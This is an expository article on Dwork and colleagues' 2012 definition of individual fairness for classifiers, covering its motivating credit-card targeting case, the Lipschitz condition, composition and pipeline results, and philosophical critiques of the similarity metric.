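# Fairness through awareness: the 2012 definition of individual fairness and the cost of enforcing it on every pair of people

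## Discrimination by automated decisions and the rules tried before 2012

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions under which people who are similar for a task should receive similar treatment in it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) gave this idea a mathematical form. The paper deals with decisions made by classifiers, which are rules that use what an organisation knows about a person to assign that person to a class, such as loan or no loan, admission or rejection, one advertisement or another. In most settings, some of the people belong to a protected group, which law, policy or ethics shields from worse treatment. In the United States, for example, credit card issuers may not discriminate by age, sex, marital status, race, colour, religion or national origin, according to the federal consumer-finance regulator (CFPB, *What information is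 a card issuer not allowed to base decisions on*).

Two simple rules against discrimination were already familiar before 2012. One required the decision-maker to ignore the protected attribute, and the other required each outcome to be given to both groups at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues argued that neither rule protects an individual, and they designed their own definition around those failures.

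The work began as a question about privacy. Cynthia Dwork was best known for differential privacy, a set of techniques for studying a database without learning about any one person in it. She told Quanta Magazine, in *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), that she had wanted another problem with a social mission. A long discussion with the computer scientist Amos Fiat started the project, and Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel posted a preprint in April 2011. Its abstract opened with the question of what others can learn about a person from the mere fact that a website showed that person a particular advertisement. Any targeting reveals something. A user who clicks on an advertisement aimed at wealthy people interested in whales reveals both the wealth and the interest to the advertiser, who wants such information in order to treat that user differently.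 When Dwork spoke about the work at Princeton in September 2011, the abstract of her talk began with discrimination instead. The five presented the paper in January 2012 at the third Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference.

### A bank, a tracking company and 66 market segments

The motivating case came from *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, an August 2010 Wall Street Journal article by Emily Steel and Julia Angwin. They reported that the bank Capital One used a tracking company, x+1, to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website before they had typed anything. When a visitor opened the card page, x+1 scanned the data passing between the page and the visitor's computer and looked up the computer's ZIP code. It then drew on the market researcher Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups, and guessed which cards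 to show based on the choices of similar Capital One customers.

Steel and Angwin had eight people try the page. One was Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, whom x+1 put in a segment called "White Picket Fences", which had a median household income of $53,901. Capital One showed her some of its least generous cards, meant for customers whose credit it rated as "average". Thomas Burney, a building contractor whose segment had a median income of $86,724, saw a single card with no annual fee and an initial interest rate of 0%.

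None of this proves discrimination. Isaac thought that the "average" category fitted her, and Capital One replied that visitors could apply for any card they wanted. Dwork and colleagues were worried about steering, the practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission told Steel and Angwin that suggesting offers is lawful, but that it could break the law if minority customers with solid credit ended up paying higher rates. Dwork argued in Quanta Magazine that advertisements matter because what people see affects them, and the credit offers, jobs and schools they are shown are part of their options in life.

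Dwork and colleagues divide classification in this case between two parties. The vendor, here Capital One, wants people classified. The data owner, here x+1, is a trusted party that holds the data about individuals. The data owner assigns each visitor to a segment, and the vendor decides which card each segment sees. The fairness constraints apply to the data owner's assignments. The vendor may say which assignments it would prefer and may use the segments as it likes, so nobody has to inspect or understand its methods. Where one bank does both jobs, its compliance division can enforce the constraints while its data miners work freely on the segments. The data owner must be trusted because no rule of this kind can help people whose data it has falsified.

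### Ignoring the protected attribute

x+1 had a defence ready. It told Steel and Angwin that none of its credit-card services used data on gender, ethnicity or age. The thought behind this defence is that a company cannot discriminate on a fact it does not have. Dwork and colleagues call the approach "fairness through blindness", and their objection is that other data can carry the missing fact. They call such data redundant encodings.

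Dwork and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation on Facebook, where users can state their sex and whether they are interested in men or women. In a 2009 study nicknamed "Gaydar", Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree found a threshold for predicting whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. A site that deleted the man's own answer could still make this prediction, because the information is in his friends' profiles. Dwork and colleagues describe the study as somewhat informal, so it is better evidence that such encodings exist than of how accurate they are. They expect the problem to be worse where a company has months or years of a person's online activity. An encoding can affect decisions even if nobody has looked for it or knows it exists.

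In the credit-card case, some encodings can be found without statistics. x+1 used no age data, yet Nielsen describes "White Picket Fences" as people aged 25 to 44 and Burney's segment as people aged 35 to 54. The segments also encode ethnicity, though more loosely. Nielsen's profile of Isaac's segment included *People en Español* as possible reading, and its profile for another tester, Teresa Britton, included rap music and a hip-hop magazine. Both guesses were wrong. Isaac speaks no Spanish, and Britton, who is white, found the suggestion stereotypical. x+1 answered that the segments "don't apply at the individual level". That is a fair reply to Britton, but it does little to defend blindness, because a segment that is often wrong about individuals can still contain more of one ethnic group than another. If a bank gives that segment worse offers, it gives that group worse offers on average.

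Lenders kept using the defence. When critics charged that the Apple Card gave women lower credit lines than men, its issuer, Goldman Sachs, replied that gender was not an input to its model, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing Bias in Algorithmic Decisions Cannot Rely on Blind Approaches*. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple and Goldman Sachs of discrimination, PaymentsJournal's *Men and Women and Credit Cards* reports. The episode is therefore not an example of harm from a redundant encoding, but it took an investigation to settle the question, because leaving gender out of the model could not rule out discrimination.

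### Equal rates for both groups

Statistical parity requires that two groups receive each outcome at the same rate. If 30% of majority visitors see the premium card, 30% of minority visitors must see it too. A bank that showed every minority visitor its worst card would violate parity, whatever data it had used to identify them. Parity has an advantage over blindness, which restricts only the inputs to a decision, because an auditor can detect the effect of a redundant encoding without finding the encoding. Dwork and colleagues regard parity as generally desirable, and under some conditions it follows from their definition of individual fairness.

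Parity is also easy to achieve in a useless way. A bank could decide whether to show each visitor the premium card by tossing the same weighted coin. Both groups would see the card at the same rate, and every individual would have the same chance of seeing it, but the bank would be ignoring everything it knew about who might want it. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a workable rule has to leave room for the vendor's interests.

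More seriously, parity fixes how many people a vendor picks from each group but not which people. Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which a vendor satisfies parity and still treats individuals badly.

"Fairness through awareness" calls the first reduced utility. In its example, an organisation wants the most talented students. Families and schools in the minority's culture steer talented students towards science and engineering and the least talented towards economics. In the majority's culture, they do the reverse. Suppose there are 900 majority students and 100 minority students, and half of each group is talented.

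| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Talented students | 450, all in economics | 50, all in engineering |
| Other students | 450, all in engineering | 50, all in economics |
| Picked by the rule "choose economists" | 450 | 50 |
| Talented students among those picked | 450 | 0 |

The organisation has picked exactly half of each group, so parity holds. Its choice was right for 90% of the people it picked, but it has turned away every talented minority student. Dwork pointed out in Quanta Magazine that someone in a hurry might settle for such a rule because the majority is so much larger that the rule is fairly accurate overall. The rule fails talented minority students because it ignores group membership. An organisation that knew which group each student came from, and how the two cultures differed, could choose majority economists and minority engineers and get 500 talented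 students out of 500. Using the protected attribute here helps both the minority and the organisation.

In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a lender approves the same share of applicants from each group, but it picks the majority applicants most likely to repay and the minority applicants least likely to. The minority borrowers default, and the lender cites their record as a reason to stop lending to the minority. Dwork and colleagues admit that this makes no business sense, but parity does not forbid it. A lender that chooses carefully among majority applicants and picks minority applicants at random will build up the same kind of bad record without intending to, which seems the more likely scenario.

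Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for the smaller groups inside it. Suppose an advertiser shows an ad to a tenth of the minority, chosen because they are likely to want the product, and to a tenth of the majority, chosen because they are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks will come from the minority, so the advertiser can infer that a user who clicks probably belongs to the minority.

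Dwork and colleagues give a harsher version with medical data. Suppose parity must hold between HIV-positive and HIV-negative people and, for illustration, that one HIV-positive person in twenty has AIDS. The data owner could put everyone with AIDS into one segment, together with a twentieth of the HIV-negative people. Both groups then enter the segment at the same rate, as parity requires. A vendor that refuses to deal with the segment excludes everyone with AIDS and loses only a twentieth of its HIV-negative customers.

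These are all thought experiments, and Dwork and colleagues offer no data on how often vendors behave this way. Their claim does not require data, because one logically consistent example is enough to show that parity does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Data would be needed to determine how much unfairness occurs in practice despite parity.

### The catalogue of discriminatory practices

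An appendix to the paper lists six practices that a good definition of fairness should rule out. The plainest is explicit discrimination, in which the vendor checks whether a person belongs to the protected group and gives members a worse outcome. In discrimination by redundant encoding, the vendor replaces that check with another that is equivalent in practice. The best-known form is redlining, in which lenders arbitrarily deny or limit services in particular neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or are people of colour. The lenders then use a person's address in place of their race.

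Dwork and colleagues then generalise redlining to cover a vendor that cuts off business with any segment in which the protected group is over-represented, even if the group is a minority there too. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 25% of a segment, a vendor that drops the segment excludes the group's members at two and a half times the rate of the population at large. Their list also includes the self-fulfilling prophecy.

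"Fairness through awareness" coined the name of the last entry, reverse tokenism. The paper considers how a bank could convincingly rebut a rejected applicant who says it turned her down because of her race. The bank could point to a majority applicant, obviously better qualified, whom it also rejected. By rejecting that one good customer, it could answer every such complaint. The token is a rejected member of the majority, rather than an accepted member of the minority as in ordinary tokenism.

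The two familiar rules do rather poorly against the practices on this list. Blindness stops only explicit discrimination. Parity does better against redlining, since a lender that refuses a mostly minority neighbourhood will usually lower the minority's overall approval rate. But the lender can raise that rate again by approving more minority applicants elsewhere in the city, which doesn't help the people in the neighbourhood. Parity does almost nothing to prevent reverse tokenism, because one extra rejection hardly changes the majority's approval rate.

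### Awareness as the opposite of blindness

The "awareness" in the title, which Dwork described in Quanta Magazine as "cross-cultural awareness", is knowledge of who is similar to whom for a given task. Among the students above, a talented minority engineer is more like a majority economist than like a majority engineer, and an organisation has to know this to choose well. Dwork and colleagues want this knowledge written down as a public measure of the distance between any two people. They require a classifier to give people who are close by this measure similar chances of each outcome, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition.

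A rule of this form matches how many discrimination complaints begin, with one person comparing herself to another. Dwork and colleagues cite the class action against Wal-Mart, which started when a female employee sued because a man with the same job title and less experience earned $10,000 a year more. She could see that something was wrong by comparing herself to one colleague who did similar work, without statistics about women and men at the company.

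Fairness through awareness is awkward to apply to credit because the law limits what lenders may ask. PaymentsJournal notes that a lender may not ask for sex, age or marital status on a credit application. Without this information, the lender cannot adjust its comparisons of applicants to account for it. Dwork and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they credit to the computer scientist Boaz Barak. The similarity measure can also be used to test a finished classifier, and it may draw on data that the classifier never had. An outside examiner with the sensitive data could then check whether the lender treats similar people alike, but the lender would still lack the data it needs to correct a failure.

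## The definition: similar people get similar chances

Dwork and colleagues work with randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier M gives each person x a list of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome. It then draws the person's outcome at random with those probabilities. In the credit-card case, the list would hold 66 numbers, one for each market segment.

The definition compares two distances. The similarity metric, d(x,y), is a number for how different x and y are for the task (who could supply it is the subject of the next section). The outcome distance, D, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. A classifier is individually fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies the Lipschitz condition:

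D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x,y)

If d(x,y) is 0, x and y must have exactly the same chances. The less similar two people are, the more their chances may differ, up to a limit of d(x,y). Later papers often relax this limit to L·d(x,y), where L is a fixed number called the Lipschitz constant. With L = 2, the chances may differ by twice as much.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives a simple example of a violation. Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school, but one has a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows. Because the condition must hold for every pair, one such violation is enough to make the whole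 classifier unfair.

### Why the outcome has to be random

Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. Applicants one point apart are at distance 0.01, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.01. A yes/no rule gives everyone a chance of either 0 or 1. If the bank approves some applicants and rejects others, the decision changes somewhere on the scale, say between 63 and 64, and the chances of those two applicants differ by 1, a hundred times the permitted amount. The only yes/no rules that satisfy the condition are to approve everyone or to reject everyone. A randomised rule can satisfy it for every pair by approving a score of 63 with probability 63%, a score of 64 with probability 64%, and so on.

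The argument depends on a chain of people in which each person differs only slightly from the next. If the metric divided everyone into two clumps, with no distance inside a clump and the maximum distance between them, a yes/no rule could fairly accept one clump and reject the other, but few real tasks are likely to have such a metric.

Choosing at random from a short list of yes/no rules doesn't solve the problem either. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved this in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* for settings where people's characteristics vary continuously. If an organisation draws one rule from a list of ten, and at least one of the rules accepts some people and rejects others, some pair of almost identical people will have at least a one in ten chance of getting different decisions. A longer list reduces the unfairness, but no finite list removes it.

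Ordinary institutions often use sharp cutoffs. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a distance-based rule for treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. The Lipschitz condition would forbid it too, because someone one day short of the age is almost identical to someone who has just reached it. A fixed age is easy to check and nearly everyone reaches it eventually, but the condition doesn't take either advantage into account.

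### Two ways to measure the gap between chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two outcome distances. For two lists of probabilities P and Q, the total variation distance adds up the differences over all outcomes a and halves the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

With only two outcomes, such as loan or no loan, this is just the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. The log-ratio distance looks for the outcome on which the two lists differ by the largest factor, and takes the natural logarithm of that factor:

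D_∞(P, Q) = max over a of ln( max{ P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a) } )

Suppose there are three market segments. One visitor lands in them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.1. The largest ratio, in the last segment, is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the log-ratio distance is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

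Under the log-ratio distance, the Lipschitz condition means that neither person's chance of any outcome can be more than e^d(x,y) times the other's. When d(x,y) is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. The table shows what each distance permits at this value of d(x,y) for a decision with two outcomes.

| x's chance of a loan | y's permitted chance, total variation | y's permitted chance, log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
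| 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 0% to 11% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 10% | 0% to 20% | 9.0% to 11.1% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 45.2% to 54.8% |
| 99% | 89% to 100% | 98.9% to 99.1% |

The two distances differ most when an outcome is rare. If a scholarship goes to about one applicant in a hundred, total variation lets one of two similar applicants have eleven times the other's chance. The log-ratio distance prevents this, but as the top row of the table shows, if one person has no chance of an outcome, nobody at a finite distance from that person can have any chance of it either, so a bank that wanted to reject hopeless applicants with certainty would have to reject everyone.

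Dwork and colleagues lean towards the log-ratio distance for a different reason, its scale. Total variation never exceeds 1, so whoever builds the metric has to fit all differences between people into the range from 0 to 1, with very dissimilar people close to 1. The log-ratio distance has no upper limit, so the metric can place similar people at distances far below 1 and dissimilar people at distances far above it. If two dissimilar people are at a distance of 3, for example, and one has a 1% chance, the other may have a chance of up to about 20%.

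For the same metric, the log-ratio version is stricter than the total variation version. Dwork and colleagues use the inequality D_tv ≤ 1 − e^(−D_∞) ≤ D_∞, so any classifier fair under the log-ratio distance is also fair under total variation. Much of the later work uses total variation, which makes the arithmetic easier.

### What the condition lets through

A rule that gives everybody the same chances always satisfies the condition, because the outcome distance between any two people is then 0. A fair classifier therefore exists for every metric. The weighted coin, which made statistical parity look empty, also satisfies the condition. To choose a better rule than the coin, Dwork and colleagues rely on the vendor's loss, a measure of how bad the vendor considers each possible decision.

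Fleisher turns the point into an objection. Suppose a system advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded at college can rightly complain that it was unfair. In another case, a system that scores people's risk of reoffending starts out individually fair, and its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason.

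Whether raising everyone's scores by the same amount satisfies the definition depends on the outcome distance used. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the total variation distance does too, but the ratios change. Suppose two people have chances of 0.6 and 0.5 of being labeled "high risk", and both chances rise by 0.3. Their chances of avoiding the label fall from 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2, so one person is now twice as likely as the other to avoid it. The log-ratio distance between them rises from 0.22 to 0.69, which may well be more than the metric allows. Rejecting everyone satisfies the definition under either distance.

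Whether these cases refute the definition depends on whether fairness is always a matter of comparison. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness notions should be based on comparisons, and that any unfairness to individuals should leave finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition fits this description, since two people and their chances are enough to prove a violation. Someone who takes this view can say that the college wronged its applicants without being unfair to any of them relative to the others. That reply saves the definition by narrowing what "fairness" means, but Fleisher's cases still show that a classifier can satisfy the condition and treat people badly.

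The condition also leaves open who gets the better chance. The distance between two people is the same in both directions, so swapping a stronger applicant's 80% chance with a weaker applicant's 60% doesn't affect whether the condition is met. Dwork and colleagues intended this, so that an advertiser looking for people with good credit and one looking for people with poor credit can both be fair under the same metric. But the condition would also allow a college to prefer its weakest applicants.

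The definition places little limit on how differently two very dissimilar people can be treated. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a tenth belong to a minority and the metric splits everyone into two distant groups, roughly by credit score. With 1,000 people, the low-score group would contain 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the high-score group 10 and 810. The low-score group would normally see an advertisement for a reasonable offer on worse terms. A vendor hostile to the minority could replace it with an insulting advertisement designed to drive customers away. Everyone in that group would see the same advertisement, so the condition would still hold. The vendor would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority.

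Even very similar people can end up with different outcomes, because the condition covers only their chances. If two applicants have chances of 50% and 51% and the bank makes a separate random draw for each, one gets the loan and the other doesn't about half the time. Wu and colleagues describe a very simple remedy. The bank draws a single random threshold between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose chance is at least that high. Each person's chance of approval stays the same, but these two applicants now get different answers only when the threshold falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which happens 1% of the time.

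A shared threshold makes the total number of approvals unpredictable. If a thousand applicants all have a 50% chance, separate draws approve about 500, while a shared threshold approves all or none. Wu and colleagues also give a compromise for metrics that allow locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that sorts similar items into the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones. This compromise keeps the total close to its expected value with only a modest loss of fairness.

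Another difficulty arises when people want different things. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that requiring similar outcomes can give the people it is meant to protect outcomes they like less. For example, two job seekers may be equally qualified, but one wants to teach and the other wants to write software. The Lipschitz condition requires a website to show each kind of job advertisement to both equally often, although both would prefer to see advertisements for the jobs they want. Envy-freeness, an older standard under which nobody prefers another person's outcome to their own, would permit the website to show them those advertisements instead.

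### Further processing, and the link to privacy

The vendor can use the segments as it likes without violating the Lipschitz condition. Under both outcome distances, if a classifier satisfies the condition and someone then converts its outcomes into other outcomes by a fixed or random rule, the combined process satisfies the condition too.

The reason is easiest to see with the log-ratio distance. Suppose y's chance of landing in each segment is at most 1.1 times x's. A person's chance of seeing a particular card is the sum of their chances of landing in each segment, weighted by how often the bank shows that segment the card. The weights are the same for both people, so y's total is also at most 1.1 times x's. The same holds for total variation in the three-segment example. If the bank shows its premium card to the first two segments, the visitors' chances of seeing it are 0.8 and 0.7. If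 it chooses the first and third, both chances are 0.7. No choice of segments produces a gap larger than 0.1, the original distance.

The guarantee holds only if the vendor decides based on the segment alone. If a bank also considered a visitor's address, it would be making a new classification that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Differential privacy is a special case of the definition. Databases take the place of people, and answers to a researcher's question take the place of outcomes. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that appear in one but not in the other, where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the privacy protection. With the log-ratio distance, the Lipschitz condition is then exactly ε-differential privacy. If ε is 0.1 and some answer has a 1% chance, adding or removing one person's record can change that chance only to between about 0.9%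 and 1.1%, so the answer reveals little about that person.

Dwork and colleagues extend the analogy to the researcher in privacy and the vendor in fairness. The researcher wants an answer close to the truth, the vendor wants an accurate picture of each individual, and the aim in both settings is to give them the best result that the condition allows. Distance is much less contentious in privacy, however, where it is only a count of records.

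### Fair classifiers that are unfair together

Differential privacy also gives a predictable guarantee when a database is analysed more than once. If one analysis satisfies it with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, found no equally reliable rule for fairness.

In their main example, each student has a qualification between 0 and 1, and the distance between two students is the difference between their qualifications. Every college admits each student with a probability equal to the student's qualification. Take one student at 0.5 and another at 0.01. The distance between them is 0.49, and so is the gap between their chances at each college, so each college is fair. But students care most about getting in somewhere. If both apply to the same two colleges, both colleges reject the stronger student with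 probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so that student has a 0.75 chance of at least one place. The weaker student's chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02. The gap is now 0.73, well over the permitted 0.49.

With two identical colleges, the original gap is multiplied by 2 minus the sum of the two students' chances at one college, here 1.49. The gap grows whenever those chances add up to less than 1, but it can never more than double. With many more colleges it shrinks again, because almost everyone gets in somewhere. In this example, that takes 71 applications from each student, but Dwork and Ilvento expect real students to send five or ten. They also found that if the system is fair and every student already has at least an even chance of a place somewhere, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair.

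Repetition of this kind only widens an existing difference, and equally qualified students who apply to the same colleges keep equal chances. Competition between different tasks, however, can give unequal chances even to people who should be treated identically. Dwork and Ilvento consider a web page with room for one advertisement, wanted by an employer and by a seller of household goods. If both bid, the seller always wins. If the seller bids for a person with probability p and the employer with probability p′, the person sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p)p′. Suppose two women are equally qualified and the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The seller bids for one with probability 0.6, perhaps because she is a new parent, and for the other with probability 0.1. The first woman sees the job advertisement 32% of the time and the second 72%, though the distance between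 them for this job is 0.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that such classifiers exist for any two tasks whose metrics include intermediate distances, whatever rule decides which ad gets the space. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, so they point to observational work. In one such study, by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, advertisers' demand for the attention of some demographic groups led to uneven delivery of ads meant to be gender-neutral. An employer who wanted few women in a technical role could also produce the effect deliberately, by advertising a second job aggressively to women so that its ad filled the space where they would have seen the first.

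Their remedy is to choose the task before looking at the person. The website picks the employer or the seller at random, with the same probabilities for every visitor, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each is equally likely to be picked, both women see the job 40% of the time. The method needs no cooperation between advertisers, but it shows fewer advertisements because the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser does not want the visitor.

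For some combinations, it is unclear which metric should apply to the whole. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally qualified students, two who can pay their own way and eight who need help. The financial aid office has limited money, so it offers every student a full package with the same probability p. Admissions and aid both treat the ten identically, but the two who can pay will certainly attend, while each of the other eight will attend with probability p.

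### Pipelines

Organisations hire and promote in stages, and people who drop out at one stage never reach the next. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, studied the simplest version, in which a company selects a team and later scores its members for bonuses or promotion. They found that two stages are enough to produce unfairness of any size, even if the company selects the team fairly and scores the members of each team fairly relative to one another. This is because a member's score can depend on who else is on the team, and similar people may have very different teammates.

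In their worked example, two teams of five each share a bonus pool of 100. Alice and Eve are on one team and Frank is on the other, and all three have a qualification of 0.8. The scoring rule gives as much as it can to the best-qualified members while respecting the Lipschitz condition inside each team. Alice and Eve share the top bonus on their team, at 35 each, while Frank, whose teammates are weaker, gets 57. George, on Frank's team, gets 36 with a qualification of 0.6, while Bob, on Alice's team, gets 25 with 0.7. If each team's members instead get equal bonuses based on the team's average quality, the advantage reverses, and everyone on Alice's team gets 60 while everyone on Frank's gets 40.

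A well-meant policy can have the same effect. If a company keeps its most talented minority employees together for mutual support, they compete with each other for promotion, while talented majority employees stand out on weaker teams. Spreading the minority employees out solves that problem but lowers their pay if the company gives everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance. An auditor who checked the hiring and pay stages separately would find nothing wrong with either.

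Group standards of fairness have a similar weakness. One such standard, equal opportunity, requires that qualified people have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group. *From Models to Systems* (2024), which extends the analysis of pipelines to recommender systems, reports that earlier work on equal opportunity by Bower and co-authors found that stages that are fair on their own can form an unfair pipeline.

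Dwork and colleagues propose solving the problem at the hiring stage. A company often doesn't know its future pay policy when it hires, but it may be able to say which kinds of policy it will consider. It can then select teams so that similar people have similar chances of ending up in teams where those policies would treat them alike. If pay never depends on teammates, any fair selection works. The more pay depends on teammates, the less freedom the company has in choosing teams.

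The company must also decide when to compare people's chances. Suppose Alice and Bob are at a distance of 0.1, each has a 10% chance of being hired, and they never appear on the same team. If Alice is certain to be promoted once hired and Bob is certain not to be, their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%. That gap is within the limit if the company compares their chances before the hiring decision, but after an offer their chances are 100% and 0%, a gap ten times the limit. Dwork and colleagues think the later comparison may matter more for bonuses and promotions that come long after hiring, and the earlier one when the stages follow closely, as when a company screens résumés and interviews immediately afterwards.

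## The similarity metric and whether anyone can supply it

Dwork and colleagues give exact formulas for the outcome distance but leave the similarity metric for other people to provide. They call the metric "(hypothetical)" in their abstract and say that justifying its availability is one of the most challenging parts of the framework.

Each task needs its own similarity metric, since two people may be alike as borrowers and very different as patients. Ideally the metric expresses ground truth, meaning how similar the two really are for that task. Where nobody knows the ground truth, the metric may be the best approximation that society can agree on, and Dwork and colleagues expect this to be the usual case. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they assume that the metric is public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They imagine that a regulator would impose it or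 a civil rights organisation would propose it, with only the loss function reflecting the vendor's wishes.

The mathematical requirements are much lighter. According to a footnote, d(x,y) must only be nonnegative and the same in both directions, with d(x,x) = 0. A metric in the usual sense also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z), which means a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route. Dwork and colleagues use this inequality in some of their theorems about groups, but the definition works without it. Suppose a regulator's table puts Ann 0.1 from Bea and Bea 0.1 from Cal, but Ann 0.9 from Cal. The 0.9 has no effect, because under total variation Ann's and Cal's chances may each differ from Bea's by at most 0.1, and so from each other's by at most 0.2.

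Setting the distance between two people too low can therefore affect more people than setting it too high. If the regulator sets it too high, a chain of shorter distances may cancel the error. A distance set too low limits how differently a classifier can treat that pair and everyone close to either of them.

Dwork and colleagues argue that institutions already use metrics without calling them that. Lenders have credit scores, some colleges combine grades with test scores, and advertisers assume that people who buy one product in one ZIP code resemble people who buy another product somewhere else. They propose making such metrics public. They acknowledge that credit scores are a slightly misleading model, because a single number looks like a measure of quality. A distance based on many attributes doesn't clearly rank people from worse to better.

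### The charge of emptiness

The principle that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle, and philosophers have complained for decades that it is empty. Binns applies this complaint to individual fairness in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Two applicants of different sexes count as similar only if somebody has decided to leave sex out of the comparison. The principle gives no reason for leaving it out, or for protecting some characteristics but not others.

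Fleisher uses this to argue that the definition is circular. Applying the Lipschitz condition requires a metric, and building the metric requires deciding which differences between people it is fair to count, and how heavily. That decision is already a judgment about fairness, so the condition presupposes what it was meant to define.

One imagined university trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system accurately picks students who will succeed, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. A second imagined university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric in which race affects the distances between applicants. Fleisher thinks the first system is plainly worse, but that judgment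 requires a view about fairness that the condition doesn't supply.

The premises are hard to deny, and Dwork and colleagues probably wouldn't deny them, since their "awareness" consists of this kind of judgment. The circularity argument defeats the claim that similar treatment *defines* fairness, but the condition can still test whether decisions are consistent with a stated view. Fleisher concedes that once people have made their judgments, a metric gathers them in one place and the condition picks out decisions that conflict with them. This is useful because a panel may agree on how to compare applicants and still not know whether a classifier's decisions on 100,000 of them match that agreement.

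Fleisher also considers a defence based on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. If accepting individual fairness produced a good fit, that would be a reason to believe it. Fleisher answers that many well-supported beliefs are not definitions, so this support would not make individual fairness a definition of fairness.

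Binns also starts from the premise that deciding what is relevant to a task involves moral judgment, but draws a more favorable conclusion from it, which is that whoever builds the metric can put concerns about social disadvantage into it. For example, if two candidates have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, a policymaker may reasonably conclude that the second-language candidate is more able and set the distances accordingly. Such a metric would follow luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not end up worse off through bad luck, as opposed to their own choices.

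The need for moral judgment also makes it risky to borrow a metric designed for something else. AALIM, an IBM project, helped cardiologists by using heart sounds, ultrasound videos, electrocardiograms and physicians' reports to find patients similar to the one they were treating. Dwork and colleagues suggested that similarity data of this kind might one day help ensure that health insurers treat similar patients alike. Fleisher doubts that AALIM contains the necessary moral judgments. An electrocardiogram can show that two people have the same heart defect, for instance, but not whether an insurer may fairly charge more for a defect that someone was born with.

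### When the data are a poor guide to similarity

Even people who agree on what should count may be unable to observe it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish two spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to base a decision on, with the correct distances between people. The observed space contains what somebody has measured. A college may care about grit but have only a questionnaire score, and an employer may care how well applicants know the job but have only their years of experience.

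One way to connect the spaces is to assume that the observed distance between any two people differs from the true distance by no more than a small amount. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". Under it, a classifier that is fair by the observed distances is also approximately fair by the true ones. For example, if the amount is 0.02, a classifier that keeps the difference between any two people's chances within their observed distance also keeps it within their true distance plus 0.02.

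The assumption fails under structural bias, where measurement distorts the distances between groups more than those within them. Friedler and colleagues cite Santelices and Wilson, who found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American test-takers. Two equally able applicants from different groups may then be far apart in the observed space. A classifier can give them very different chances, and an auditor who uses the observed distances will find no violation.

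Friedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can know the metric the 2012 paper requires unless the observed data are accurate or somebody supplies the link between the two spaces. They therefore class the paper as assuming that "what you see is what you get". This seems a little harsh, because Dwork and colleagues ask for real similarity and allow a metric to be adjusted by hand, as some colleges do with the test scores of disadvantaged students. Such an adjustment supplies a small part of the link between the two spaces.

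The label fits better where researchers calculate similarity directly from a dataset. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) observes that the principle can be applied only after someone has specified a meaningful comparison structure. Its experiments compute similarity from a projected and standardised version of the recorded features. This is practical for testing an algorithm, but any bias in how those features were recorded carries over into the distances.

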